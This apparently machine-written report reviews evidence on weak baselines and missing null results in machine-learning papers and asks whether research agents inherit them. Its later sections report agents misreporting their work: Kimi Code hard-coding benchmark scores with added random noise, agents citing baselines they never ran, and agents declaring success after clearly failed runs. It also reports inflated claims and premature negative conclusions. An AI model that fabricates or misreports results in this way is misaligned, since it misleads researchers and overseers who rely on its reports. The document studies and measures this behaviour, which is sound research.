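# Do language models trained on machine-learning papers inherit weak baselines and positive-result bias?

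## Weak baselines, missing null results and how a model could learn them

In most machine-learning papers, researchers propose a method, train one model with it and another with an established method, and report how much better the first model scored. Two habits can make the new method look better than it is: researchers put less work into the established method than into their own, and they seldom publish the ideas that failed. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from these papers, and researchers now use them to design, run and write up experiments. Do these models repeat the two habits, and if so, did they get them from the papers or from something else in the way people build and use them?

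### The terms

A *baseline* is an existing or simple method that authors compare with a new one. For a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a network's internal numbers, or weights, during training), the baseline is usually AdamW, which most developers of language models already use. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. A *configuration* is one complete set of hyperparameter values, and the *tuning budget* is the number of configurations, or the amount of computing, used to find good settings for one method. If a team tries 20 learning rates for its own optimizer and one for AdamW, the tuning budgets are 20 and 1.

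AdamW would then be a *weak baseline*. A baseline is weak if it is under-tuned, outdated or wrongly implemented, or if authors chose it although a stronger or simpler one was available. A strong baseline can take more work than people expect. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, lists nine things to tune for AdamW alone, from the learning rate and batch size to numerical precision. It also points out that a comparison can be unfair to a new optimizer if that optimizer is run with AdamW's settings.

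An *ablation* removes one component of a system and measures how much the score drops. For example, researchers might remove the frequency-analysis part of a deepfake detector and test it again. A *null result* is an experiment that finds no reliable advantage for the idea being tested. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) reports one for a deepfake detector whose frequency-analysis parts brought no detectable gain once every version used the same training recipe. *Positive framing* is wording or selection that presents a null or mixed result as a gain. For example, a method might beat its baseline on two of nine datasets, and the abstract might mention only those two.

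### Twenty tries against one

An unequal tuning budget can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose each method's scores across configurations follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Researchers try 20 configurations of the new method and report the best score, but run the baseline only once. If the scores are independent, the new method's expected reported score is about 1.9 points, while the baseline's is zero.

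The best of $n$ independent tries falls below $x$ only if all $n$ of them do, which happens with probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. The expected best score is therefore

$$E_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx .$$

| Configurations tried for the new method | Expected lead over a baseline with one try | Chance that the new method comes out ahead |
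|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |

With 20 tries, the new method appears about 1.87 points better than the baseline, although the two are equally good. The last column can be calculated by counting, without an integral. Each of the 21 configurations has the same chance of being the best, and 20 of them belong to the new method, so it wins with probability 20/21.

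If the baseline also gets 20 tries, the expected gap is zero. One method will still come out ahead by chance in any single comparison, so leaving out failures creates a separate bias. If many teams run this fair comparison and publish only when their new method wins, half of them will publish, and the average published gain will be about 0.6 points even though the new methods are no better than the baseline.

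The example treats the baseline's one configuration as a random draw. If earlier users had refined the default for the same task, it would score above the mean and the gap would shrink, while a default carried over from another model might score below the mean.

Reviewers often ask authors to repeat their runs with new random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so repeats with different seeds show how much a score varies by luck. They do not reveal the tuning gap, because each method keeps the same configuration in every repeat. Suppose luck alone moves a score by 0.3 points (again a standard deviation), and the authors picked their best configuration after running each one once. New seeds remove the part of the lead that came from luck and leave about 1.79 points. With five seeds per method, that lead has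 a standard error of about 0.19, so it is more than nine standard errors from zero, and the extra runs only make the wrong conclusion look more secure.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared how much scores varied across configurations and across seeds. They used simulated robot-control tasks and Atari games, where a program learns to act from recorded data. Scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of 731 pairings of an algorithm with a dataset, and in 83% after they removed outlying configurations. Within the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal, which suggests that the danger is mainly in baselines that were never close to well tuned. In the robot-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the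 algorithms took longer to settle, so a team can find a strong configuration well before it can reliably compare algorithms. None of these tasks involves a language model, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

One remedy is to report the tuning budget along with the score. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of configurations tried, estimated from the trials of one random search. Readers can then compare two methods at the same budget, even if the original experiments used different ones.

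### The record of human-written papers

The clearest count of both habits together comes from computational physics. Engineers predict how fluids move by solving partial differential equations with numerical algorithms refined over decades, and many machine-learning papers propose neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every such paper available by April 2023 that compared its method's speed, or some proxy for speed, with that of a conventional solver. They found 82 papers, of which 76 claimed to outperform the conventional solver.

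They then checked each claimed win against two rules. The methods had to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, since a conventional solver also runs faster when it can be less accurate, and the conventional solver had to be an efficient one for the equation in question. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, fourteen passed and two were doubtful. These verdicts are the judgment of two specialists, though they passed a paper on a rule whenever they were unsure. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains. They also reran the comparison for ten papers with a stronger baseline, which beat the neural network in seven. One network that its authors had called up to 1,000 times faster was about 10 times slower, and another's advantage fell from 1,000 times to 7 times.

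Failures rarely appear in this literature. Only 4 of the 82 papers reported that the network did worse than the conventional solver. In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results: 220 gave only positive ones, 12 gave both positive and negative ones, and none gave only negative ones. These figures alone don't show whether negative results are being suppressed, since a field in which most ideas work would produce similar figures. McGreivy and Hakim therefore looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know are slower than conventional solvers on these problems. Of the 76 papers that claimed the network did better, 80% put the speed comparison in the abstract. Of the 60 papers on physics-informed networks, 8% did, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. Researchers who never hoped for speed have less reason to measure it, which may account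 for some of the difference, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain without some preference for reporting positive results. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting but not proof, and their review covers only one subfield.

Language-model research also has weak baselines. Several papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested an AdamW training recipe that many of those papers had used. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW train a model with 100 million weights up to twice as fast, which matches the largest speedup claimed for the new optimizers.

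Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. For each optimizer they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the error by more than a small threshold, and repeated this until no change helped. They calculated each rival's speedup by estimating how much training data AdamW would need to match the rival's error and dividing that by the amount the rival had used. No speedup exceeded 1.4 times. The better optimizers kept a lead of about 1.3 times on models of up to roughly half a billion weights, but the advantage fell to about 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion. Retuning therefore shrank the gains but did not eliminate them. The paper that introduced Soap, one of the ten rivals, was among the few for which AdamW had been tuned separately, and its claim of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured, which supports the diagnosis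 of undertuned baselines.

Giving both methods the same settings would not have been fair either. Lion, another rival, worked best with a weight decay (a pull that keeps weights small) of about 0.6, against 0.1 for AdamW. The organisers of AlgoPerf, a public contest for optimizers, handle this problem by fixing the tuning budget in the rules. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on a track in which each entrant submits one configuration for all nine training tasks. The entry that came second out of 13 had settings that made it in effect a well-tuned AdamW.

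A case like this doesn't show how common the habit is, but *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers that propose refinements of LoRA. LoRA adapts a trained language model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Forty-six of the papers gave results at one fixed learning rate, and only one paper considered all three of the settings that matter most. A fixed learning rate doesn't necessarily favour the new method, but authors have a reason to adjust it only when their method loses. When Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine refinements over the same wide ranges, the best scores were within 1 to 2% of one another, although one of the nine had been introduced with a claimed gain of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning tests.

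A baseline can get as many tuning runs as the new method and still be weak if the search leaves out a setting that matters. Some researchers train a language model on artificial data, such as patterns from simulated grids of cells, before it sees any ordinary text, and have reported that it then predicts text better. One paper on this technique, *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), describes a search over learning rate and weight decay for both the baseline and the new method, which is more than most of the LoRA papers did. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a gain of 5.4% from such grids, but found that it depended on the initial values of the weights that represent words. Drawing those values from a narrower range improved both methods, and the baseline more, which closed the gap. The technique kept an advantage when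 the artificial data was used in addition to very little ordinary text, at 50 and 100 million tokens (word fragments), but not at a billion.

The evidence that null results are missing from machine learning as a whole is thinner and rests more on argument than on counting. *Reproducibility* (2025), an essay on AI governance, says that AI researchers seldom publish negative results and gives reasons familiar from other sciences: journals reject them, writing them up takes time, and few people cite them. *Position* (2025) complains that machine-learning conferences also lack a clear place for papers that refute earlier ones, and argues for a dedicated track.

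Indirect evidence comes from medicine. In studies that use machine learning to recognise brain disorders from scans or speech, published accuracy falls as the number of patients rises, although learning theory predicts the opposite. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) attribute this to selective publication and to models that fit their own test data. Accuracy varies widely among small studies, and those that score high by chance tend to be published. After a statistical correction for both effects, the estimated range contained the accuracy of a later, larger study for Alzheimer's disease and for schizophrenia, but was too high for autism.

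Some psychology journals accept studies before the results are known, in a format called a Registered Report. This gives psychology a comparison group that machine learning lacks. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a positive-result share of 96% in ordinary papers and 44% in Registered Reports. Suppression may not explain the whole difference, since researchers may choose riskier questions for Registered Reports, but the gap still shows how far the published record can differ from what experiments find.

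### From papers to models

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, including research papers, one token at a time, and so picks up whatever regularities help it predict the next token. In *post-training*, its developers shape it further with demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, and rewards. An *outcome-based reward* depends on the score or verdict the model reaches, not on how it got there. If a developer rewards a model whenever its new method beats the baseline, the model gets the same reward for weakening the baseline as for improving the method.

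A *research agent* is a language model that plans, codes, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. Its *scaffold* is the program that supplies its tools, instructions and memory, along with the rules for choosing among its attempts. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes the usual system, which retrieves literature, generates hypotheses, runs code, drafts a paper, and passes the draft to an automated reviewer that helps select what to keep.

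Models also do smaller parts of this work. Stern and colleagues tuned some hyperparameters with a language model that read the results of earlier trials and proposed the next configuration. They found that it needed fewer trials than a standard statistical tuner. In such a setup, the strength of the baseline depends on how many trials each method gets, and in a research agent the model or its scaffold may decide that number. A scaffold that keeps the best of 20 variants of the new idea but runs the baseline once would reproduce the 1.87-point illusion even if the model were unbiased.

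The *imitation hypothesis* is that models show these habits because the papers they learned from show them. The *reward hypothesis* is that models show them because training or selection favoured impressive outcomes. In the essay on publishing failure, Lee argues for a form of the imitation hypothesis, in which a model trained mostly on successes learns a distorted picture of how often experiments succeed. Lee proposes experiments to test this but does not run them. Both hypotheses can be true, and Chauhan combines them, treating publication bias as a property of the training data and automated review as a selection pressure that determines which research hypotheses survive into the next round.

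## How agents choose and tune the methods they compare against

A research agent makes many of the choices that weakened baselines in human-written papers. It picks the methods to compare against, decides how many configurations of each to try, and reports the scores. Agents tend to compare their ideas with older methods, and some report scores for baselines they never ran. Unequal tuning inflated optimizer and LoRA results in human-written papers, but nobody seems to have published a count of the tuning trials that agents give their own methods and the baselines. However, agents have beaten well-tuned baselines by more than tuning can explain, and a recent model usually builds a strong baseline when asked.

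### Four faults

A comparison can go wrong in at least four ways, and each needs a different kind of check.

| Fault | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal tuning | Twenty learning rates for the new optimizer, one for AdamW | A log of every run, sorted by method |
| Missing simple comparison | A neural network with no linear model or decision trees beside it | Someone to build the simple model |
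| Outdated baseline | A 2026 method compared only with rivals from 2021 | Knowledge of the recent literature |
| Baseline never run | A row of scores with no matching code or logs | The paper's artifacts (its code, logs and raw results) |

A paper can have one of these faults without the others. An agent might choose this year's best baseline but run it only once with default settings, or it might carefully tune a baseline from 2021.

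Authors often copy a rival method's score from its original paper instead of running the method themselves. This is acceptable if they say so and if the data and evaluation match. Presenting the copied score as a fresh run is closer to fabrication than to using a weak baseline.

Of the four problems, only baselines that were never run have a published rate in agents' papers, and that rate also includes invented methods. Researchers have observed outdated baselines but haven't counted them. The evidence on missing simple comparisons consists of reviewers' complaints about related problems, and no one has directly measured unequal tuning.

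### Equal compute, equal care and inherited settings

"Tuned less than the new method" sounds precise, but two common cases test the definition.

Suppose one run of the new method takes ten hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and one run of the baseline takes one hour. If each method gets 100 hours, the new method gets 10 configurations and the baseline gets 100. Under the assumptions of the 20-configurations example, the expected best scores are 1.54 and 2.51 points, so the baseline would lead by about one point even if the methods were equally good. If each method gets 10 configurations, the expected gap is zero, but the new method uses ten times as much computing. Equal compute suits a claim about what a user gets from a fixed amount of computing, including tuning, while equal numbers of configurations suit a claim about which method is better after tuning.

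A baseline can get as many tuning trials as the new method and still be poorly tuned, because the search can leave out a setting the baseline needs, as happened in the work on artificial pretraining data. Counting trials can therefore help detect a weak baseline, but it can't rule one out by itself.

The other case is a baseline that keeps the settings its authors chose, perhaps for a different task. A small extension of the earlier formula gives the size of the resulting gap. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a configuration's score on the old task and its score on the new one, and let $E_n$ be the expected best of $n$ tries, as before. The configuration that won on the old task has an expected score of $\rho E_n$ on the new one (with normal scores and the same spread on both tasks). A new method that gets $n$ fresh tries on the new task then has an expected lead of

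$$(1-\rho)\,E_n .$$

With 20 tries on each side, the lead is zero if $\rho$ is 1, about 0.19 points if $\rho$ is 0.9, and 0.93 points if $\rho$ is 0.5. So a checker can't conclude that a baseline is weak just because the agent used the default settings. The checker also has to know where the defaults came from and how similar the tasks are.

### Older rivals and dropped comparisons

The most detailed look at agents' baselines is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They built ResearchArena, a deliberately thin scaffold that gives an agent a field of computer science, short written guidelines and a computing budget, and leaves the research to the agent. They tested three agents: Claude Code, which ran on Opus 4.6, Codex, which ran on GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code, which ran on K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, from compiler optimization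 to computer vision, which produced 117 papers. Two of the researchers then checked every paper against its artifacts.

The guidelines required each agent to include at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, and to give all of them the "same compute, same tuning". They also required the agent to read the newest papers in its field first.

All three agents nevertheless tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when they cited newer ones in their related-work sections. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so it could be true of a third of the papers or most of them. Unfamiliarity with newer methods can't fully explain the choice in the papers that cited them, but those methods may also be harder to run, for example if they have no released code.

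In other papers, the agent did miss the most similar existing method. Claude Code wrote a study of how the steps in a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another. The study closely resembled a method called ShapleyPipe but neither cited it nor compared against it, so a reader couldn't tell whether the work was new or better.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often the experiments departed from the agent's own plan. Their count includes both baselines that the plan named but the code left out and planned ablations that the agent never ran, and they don't report the two separately.

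| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments planned per attempt | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Papers that departed from the plan | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Papers whose results or settings contradict the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or inaccurate references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

With 39 papers per agent, the three agents departed from their plans in 7, 8 and 13 papers, or 28 of the 117, so at most 28 lost a planned baseline. This row doesn't count cases where an agent never planned a strong baseline, so it doesn't measure how often baselines were weak. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and dropped them most often, which suggests that some comparisons disappear because the agent plans more than it carries out.

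Zhang and colleagues tested whether a shortage of computing power was limiting Codex's performance. They had it repeat its work in the eight fields that need a GPU, with three attempts per field, using eight much faster GPUs. The average score from reviewers who could see the artifacts fell slightly, from about 4.5 to 4.26 out of 10. Scores rose in three fields, stayed level in one and fell in four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limit is the agent's skill in designing experiments.

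That conclusion is better supported for overall quality than for baselines. The rerun measured review scores but not the age or strength of the rival methods, and it used the agent that planned the fewest experiments and so had the least need for extra hardware. Kimi Code might have benefited more, although it spent only 4.1 hours per paper on average, compared with 13.0 for Claude Code. Codex's record does support the conclusion in one respect. It departed from its plan more often in fields that need only a CPU (5 of 15 papers) than in fields that need a GPU (3 of 24), and a hardware shortage would produce the opposite pattern.

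A larger system drew similar complaints from human reviewers. The company Analemma ran its Fully Automated Research System (FARS) for 417 hours, during which it wrote 166 papers on AI topics. FARS turns each proposal into an ordered list of tasks and schedules the baseline experiments before the main ones. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports on 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, written by 55 volunteer researchers who had access to the code, logs and raw outputs. Reviewers criticized weak baselines in 30.1% of the reviews and missing ablations in 31.9%.

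These figures depend on how a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, categorized the reviewers' comments, and "weak baselines" could include outdated, under-tuned and badly chosen ones. The figures also count reviews, not papers. Reviewers often make the same complaint about human-written papers, but Tang and colleagues don't give a comparable rate for those. The 30.1% rate therefore shows that the problem is common in FARS papers, but not that it is more common than in human-written ones.

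### Scores for baselines that nobody ran

The FARS reviewers also checked whether each method and baseline in a paper existed in the code. Twenty-two of the 282 reviews (7.8%) describe invented methods or baselines, and 20 of those 22 also recorded a formal violation of research integrity. The category includes both baselines that the agent never ran and descriptions of the agent's own method that don't match what it implemented, so the rate for baselines alone must be lower, unless reviewers missed some.

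The rate per paper is also uncertain. Each paper had one to three reviews, so the 22 reviews could concern anywhere from 8 to 22 of the 140 papers (6% to 16%).

ResearchArena reports that 5% of Codex's papers and 77% of Kimi Code's contradicted their artifacts, although both agents worked under the same guidelines. These contradictions include changed scores, settings that differ from the code, and components that the agent never implemented. Zhang and colleagues say that Kimi Code sometimes reported baselines it had never run, but they give no separate count of these cases.

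In an extreme case, one of Kimi Code's papers proposed a way to adapt an image model to new conditions, but its code contained benchmark scores that the agent had typed in by hand. The code drew random numbers around those scores to create the results of individual runs. Readers of the paper would have seen means with plausible variation between runs, and rerunning the program with new random seeds would have produced similar results, so only someone who read the code could tell that no model had produced the numbers.

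Codex avoided most of this, partly because it attempted less. Zhang and colleagues describe many of its papers as small pilot studies, and one tested only one image model on one small dataset. Working at this scale makes a paper more honest, but it doesn't make the comparison much more useful.

### How reviewers treated negative results

A weak baseline matters most if agents also need a positive result. ResearchArena told its agents to report results that contradicted their hypotheses, and some did. Nine of the 117 papers have "negative" in the title: five by Codex, three by Claude Code and one by Kimi Code. This undercounts null results, since a paper can report one without mentioning it in the title.

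Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of automated reviewer, a Stanford system that sees only the manuscript and a panel of the three agents themselves, which could also inspect the artifacts. Both listed candid negative results as a strength, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not do. The individual scores are consistent with this. On the Stanford system, Claude Code's three openly negative papers averaged 5.97 out of 10, compared with 5.45 for all of its papers, and Codex's five averaged 4.94, compared with 4.93 for all of its papers.

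The scores show no sign that these reviewers penalised null results, so they don't support the idea that automated review pushes agents toward positive ones. But nine papers are too few for a firm comparison, and the reviewers had been told that a negative result with honest analysis can be significant.

### How much agents tune

The best evidence on tuning effort comes from prediction contests, where an agent tries to get the highest score it can. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied two open-source agents, AIDE and ML-Master, on nine tabular-data tasks. Both agents search a tree of candidate programs. They draft a solution, repair it if it crashes, and try to improve it if it works. Both agents used GPT-5-mini, and each run had two hours on 22 processor cores.

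Au and colleagues found that the agents often stopped after a few working solutions, with much of the budget left, and skipped hyperparameter tuning. They then added instructions to establish a checked baseline first, use trials that need little compute to find the settings that matter most, and tune those settings once other gains had stalled. In a second version, a language model graded the tuning in each attempt from 0 (none) to 3 (extensive), and the search favoured attempts with higher grades, especially late in the run. AIDE's average scores rose on seven of the nine tasks.

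Most of these gains may come from fewer failed runs rather than from better tuning. On one task, the average rose by 0.384 with the added instructions. In the same study's test of a debugging tool, four of the ten unaided AIDE runs on that task failed to produce a valid answer, and the other six averaged 0.969 out of a maximum of 1. If the average counts a failed run as zero, getting all four to finish would by itself add 0.388. Assuming both tests used the same unaided runs, the same arithmetic reproduces the reported gain to within 0.004 on four of the seven tasks that improved. On two others, the gain is about 0.03 larger than this arithmetic predicts.

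The instructions probably did more to help AIDE finish than to help it tune. The agents did stop early, but the score gains are weak evidence of how much this lowered their scores.

More recent agents with larger budgets tend to tune heavily. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave four commercial agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve published scientific models. Claude Opus tuned hyperparameters in 56% of the cases they analysed, Gemini in 48% and Codex in 44%. Once an agent found something that worked, it often spent the rest of its time adjusting its settings. Codex typically launched a script with more than a hundred experiments and waited for it to finish. Whether an agent tunes too little or too much seems to depend heavily on the model, the scaffold and the budget.

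Neither study measures unequal tuning, and the grades from 0 to 3 don't reveal it because they apply to a whole attempt, not to each method within it. An agent that tunes neither method makes the comparison noisy but doesn't bias it toward the new one. An agent that runs a hundred experiments could be fair or very unfair, depending on how it divides them between the methods. If it keeps adjusting its own method until that method wins and never tunes the baseline, it repeats the 20-against-one comparison on a larger scale.

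No published study appears to have taken the logs of many agent projects, assigned every run to either the new method or a baseline, and counted the distinct configurations for each. One obstacle is that most developers don't release the necessary records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Final code can show which settings the agent kept for each method, but it may not show how many others the agent tried and discarded. A count could start with ResearchArena and FARS, whose teams released logs with the papers.

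### Gains over baselines that were already tuned

One way to check whether agents' improvements come mainly from under-tuned baselines is to tune the baseline and see how much of the improvement remains. Zhong and colleagues ran a version of this test, and most of the improvement remained.

One study assembled 20 scientific benchmarks, covering problems such as carbon forecasting and the design of RNA molecules. For each benchmark, it reproduced the best published model and confirmed that the score matched the one in the original paper. The agent started from that model and worked only with training and validation data. A separate agent scored the result on test data that the first agent could not access. Claude Opus improved on the published models by 10.4% on average, Claude Sonnet by 9.6%, Gemini by 6.8% and Codex by 4.4%.

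Ten of the 20 starting models were already tuned. Seven source papers reported an explicit hyperparameter search and three reported tuning on validation data, while the other ten reported only fixed settings. The models stayed on the tasks they were built for, so any earlier tuning carried over almost fully.

On six benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues then restricted Claude Opus to tuning. It had the same time and hardware as before. It could use standard search algorithms on the settings the published code exposed, but it couldn't change the model's structure or training objective.

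| Benchmark | Starting model already tuned? | Gain from tuning alone | Mean gain with any change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (brief astronomical events) | Yes | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 4.3% | 45.9% |
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | Yes | 4.6% | 47.9% |
| DART-Eval (DNA sequences) | No | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No | 3.5% | 7.5% |

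Tuning alone produced an average gain of 2.8% across the six benchmarks, compared with 19.9% when the agent could change anything. Most of the agent's gain therefore came from something other than correcting careless settings. This is good evidence against the view that agents' apparent gains generally come from better tuning.

That result differed depending on whether the starting model had already been tuned. On the two benchmarks whose starting models had fixed settings, tuning alone recovered a little under half of the agent's gain. On the three tuned benchmarks with sizeable gains, it recovered about a tenth. (The gain on ATAT was too small to calculate a meaningful share.) Two benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if untuned baselines leave room for easy improvements. Ten of the 20 starting models had only fixed settings, and Zhong and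 colleagues ran the tuning-only test on two of those.

The test also rules out only one fault in the baselines, poor tuning. On Mars-Bench, part of the gain came from replacing the object detector RetinaNet with another existing detector, Faster R-CNN. This raised the detection score for cones in the images from 16.5 to 30.4. A stronger baseline was therefore available when the Mars-Bench baselines were chosen. Tuning RetinaNet would not have revealed this, because the problem was the choice of model.

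Zhong and colleagues supplied the baselines and verified them by hand, so their results show what agents can do from a sound baseline, but not whether agents would choose one for their own papers. In some runs, they also told the agent to try ambitious ideas first and not to tune the baseline, rerun it with other seeds or reimplement it. These instructions were part of a larger set, and with the full set, Claude Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%.

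That rule makes sense when the goal is to beat a verified score within 12 hours. In a scaffold that also writes papers, it would guarantee unequal tuning, and a reader who noticed the unequal tuning might blame the model for a choice its developers made.

### Asking for a strong baseline directly

Building a strong baseline is rarely an agent's main goal. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) made it the whole task in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They collected 36 prediction problems from papers that had each introduced a new deep-learning method in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. They gave Claude Opus 5, a newer model than those in ResearchArena, the data for each problem and asked it for a reasonable baseline. The model wrote one script, which could run for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors and couldn't use pretrained networks.

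To compare problems with different metrics, they measured how much of the published method's advantage the baseline recovered:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{M_{\text{baseline}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{published}}-M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Here $M$ is a score, and the trivial predictor is a constant guess or a fixed rule, such as always predicting the most common class. If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the published method 0.90 and the new baseline 0.88, the strength is 0.38/0.40, or 95%.

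The median strength across the 36 problems was 95.5%, and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 of them, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. Ellington and colleagues ran five attempts per problem, and 23 of the 180 produced no score. Counting those failures as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. Some baselines were not simple in the everyday sense, because the model wrote scripts that trained neural networks. More than half of the scripts that produced a score used gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

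If a half-hour script can match a third of these published methods, some of the original human-written papers probably lacked a simple comparison that would have changed their conclusions. But Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with published scores rather than rerunning the methods. They also had to reconstruct some of the tasks, so differences in the data could explain individual wins.

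On a separate set of nine problems, mean strength was 0.88 for single 30-minute attempts and 0.96 with a five-hour budget and repeated revisions, a smaller gain than one might expect from the extra effort. The difference was not statistically significant, and the model also had different information in the two conditions. In the five-hour runs, it could read task descriptions that often stated the published score, and in two of those runs it used such scores to estimate how well it was doing. The descriptions in the main experiment also often stated the score to reach, which gave the model a target that a researcher with a new problem wouldn't have.

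The original paper's text seems to have mattered less than the training data. On the nine problems, removing the text lowered the median strength from 0.88 to about 0.83, while removing the data lowered it to 0.17. The model may have seen some of the papers or datasets during pretraining, but it evidently still needed access to the data to build a good baseline.

Given these results, lack of skill is a poor explanation for weak baselines in ordinary prediction problems, at least for a model as recent as Claude Opus 5. They are weaker evidence about the ResearchArena papers, which came from earlier models and covered areas such as image generation and operating systems, where a baseline can be much harder to build. The incentives also differed, because Claude Opus 5 had no method of its own to promote and a stronger baseline was a better answer. An agent that writes a paper has to divide its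 time between its own idea and the competing methods that might outperform it, and Ellington and colleagues did not test how the model behaves in that situation.

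## How agents report experiments that did not work

When an agent's method loses to its baseline or its code never runs properly, the agent may misreport the result. Some agents have declared success after runs that plainly failed, and others have submitted the best of many nearly identical runs. In the most closely watched test, agents instead dropped their ambitious claims early and wrote papers about what doesn't work, often on evidence too thin to support that conclusion either.

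### Four kinds of misreporting

*Invention* is reporting a result that no experiment produced. In ResearchArena, for example, Kimi Code typed benchmark scores into its code. *Selective reporting* is leaving out real results that would change the conclusion, for example by running a method ten times and presenting the best run as typical.

*Inflated wording* overstates real results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that Claude Code would call its work "the first ever paper" in a field regardless of what the experiments had found. A *premature negative conclusion* rejects an idea on too little evidence. In a test described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried six ways to build a detector, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist.

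Selective reporting and inflated wording are forms of positive framing. Invented results usually make the work look better too, although an agent could also invent a null result. A premature negative conclusion is an error in the other direction, and readers can easily mistake it for honesty because the paper admits a failure. To catch it, they have to check whether the experiment could have detected a success.

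### Failed runs reported as successes

Trehan and Chopra built a pipeline of six agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and handled ideas, hypotheses, plans and evaluation. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the papers. They started from more than 135 published papers and took four ideas to the experiment stage. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

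Across these attempts, the models "consistently reported success despite clear failures". They treated degenerate outputs, such as an average error of exactly zero, as successful tests of a hypothesis. Trehan and Chopra trace part of the problem to the evaluation step, where agents read summaries written during the experiments instead of the raw logs. An optimistic summary could therefore end up in the paper without being checked against the logs.

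One failed project concerned world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. It aimed to improve on Dreamer, an established method, by changing what the network learns to reconstruct. The coding agent rewrote Dreamer in a different software framework and made several mistakes. For example, it fed the program zeros instead of the real rewards, so the component that estimates future reward had nothing to learn from. The resulting baseline performed 95% below published results, and the agents tested their hypothesis against it anyway.

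This is an extreme case of a weak baseline, caused by broken code rather than by the choice of comparison method. Beating that baseline would have been meaningless. However, the pipeline's own evaluating agent rated the implementation's fidelity as low and concluded that the experiment had failed to create the conditions for a valid test.

In another failed project, training was so slow that the coding agent replaced the planned search algorithm with a simpler one but kept the original name. Both the new method and the baseline scored almost perfectly because the test environment was very easy, so the comparison couldn't show which was better. The evaluating agent flagged the misleading name and the uninformative test. These two cases suggest that a model asked to criticise an experiment can catch problems that the model running it ignored.

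The project that succeeded produced a negative result. The agents tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. They expected a jailbreak to make a model's answers inconsistent, so they sampled several answers to each prompt and measured how much the meanings varied. The detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks. One agent then changed the project's goal from proposing the detector to explaining why it failed. The main explanation was that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, so their answers vary little.

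The first revised hypothesis largely predicted a failure that the agents had already seen on the same benchmark, so it wasn't a new test. Other revised hypotheses extended the work to a second benchmark and to larger models. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this one, and its reviewers praised the clear negative finding.

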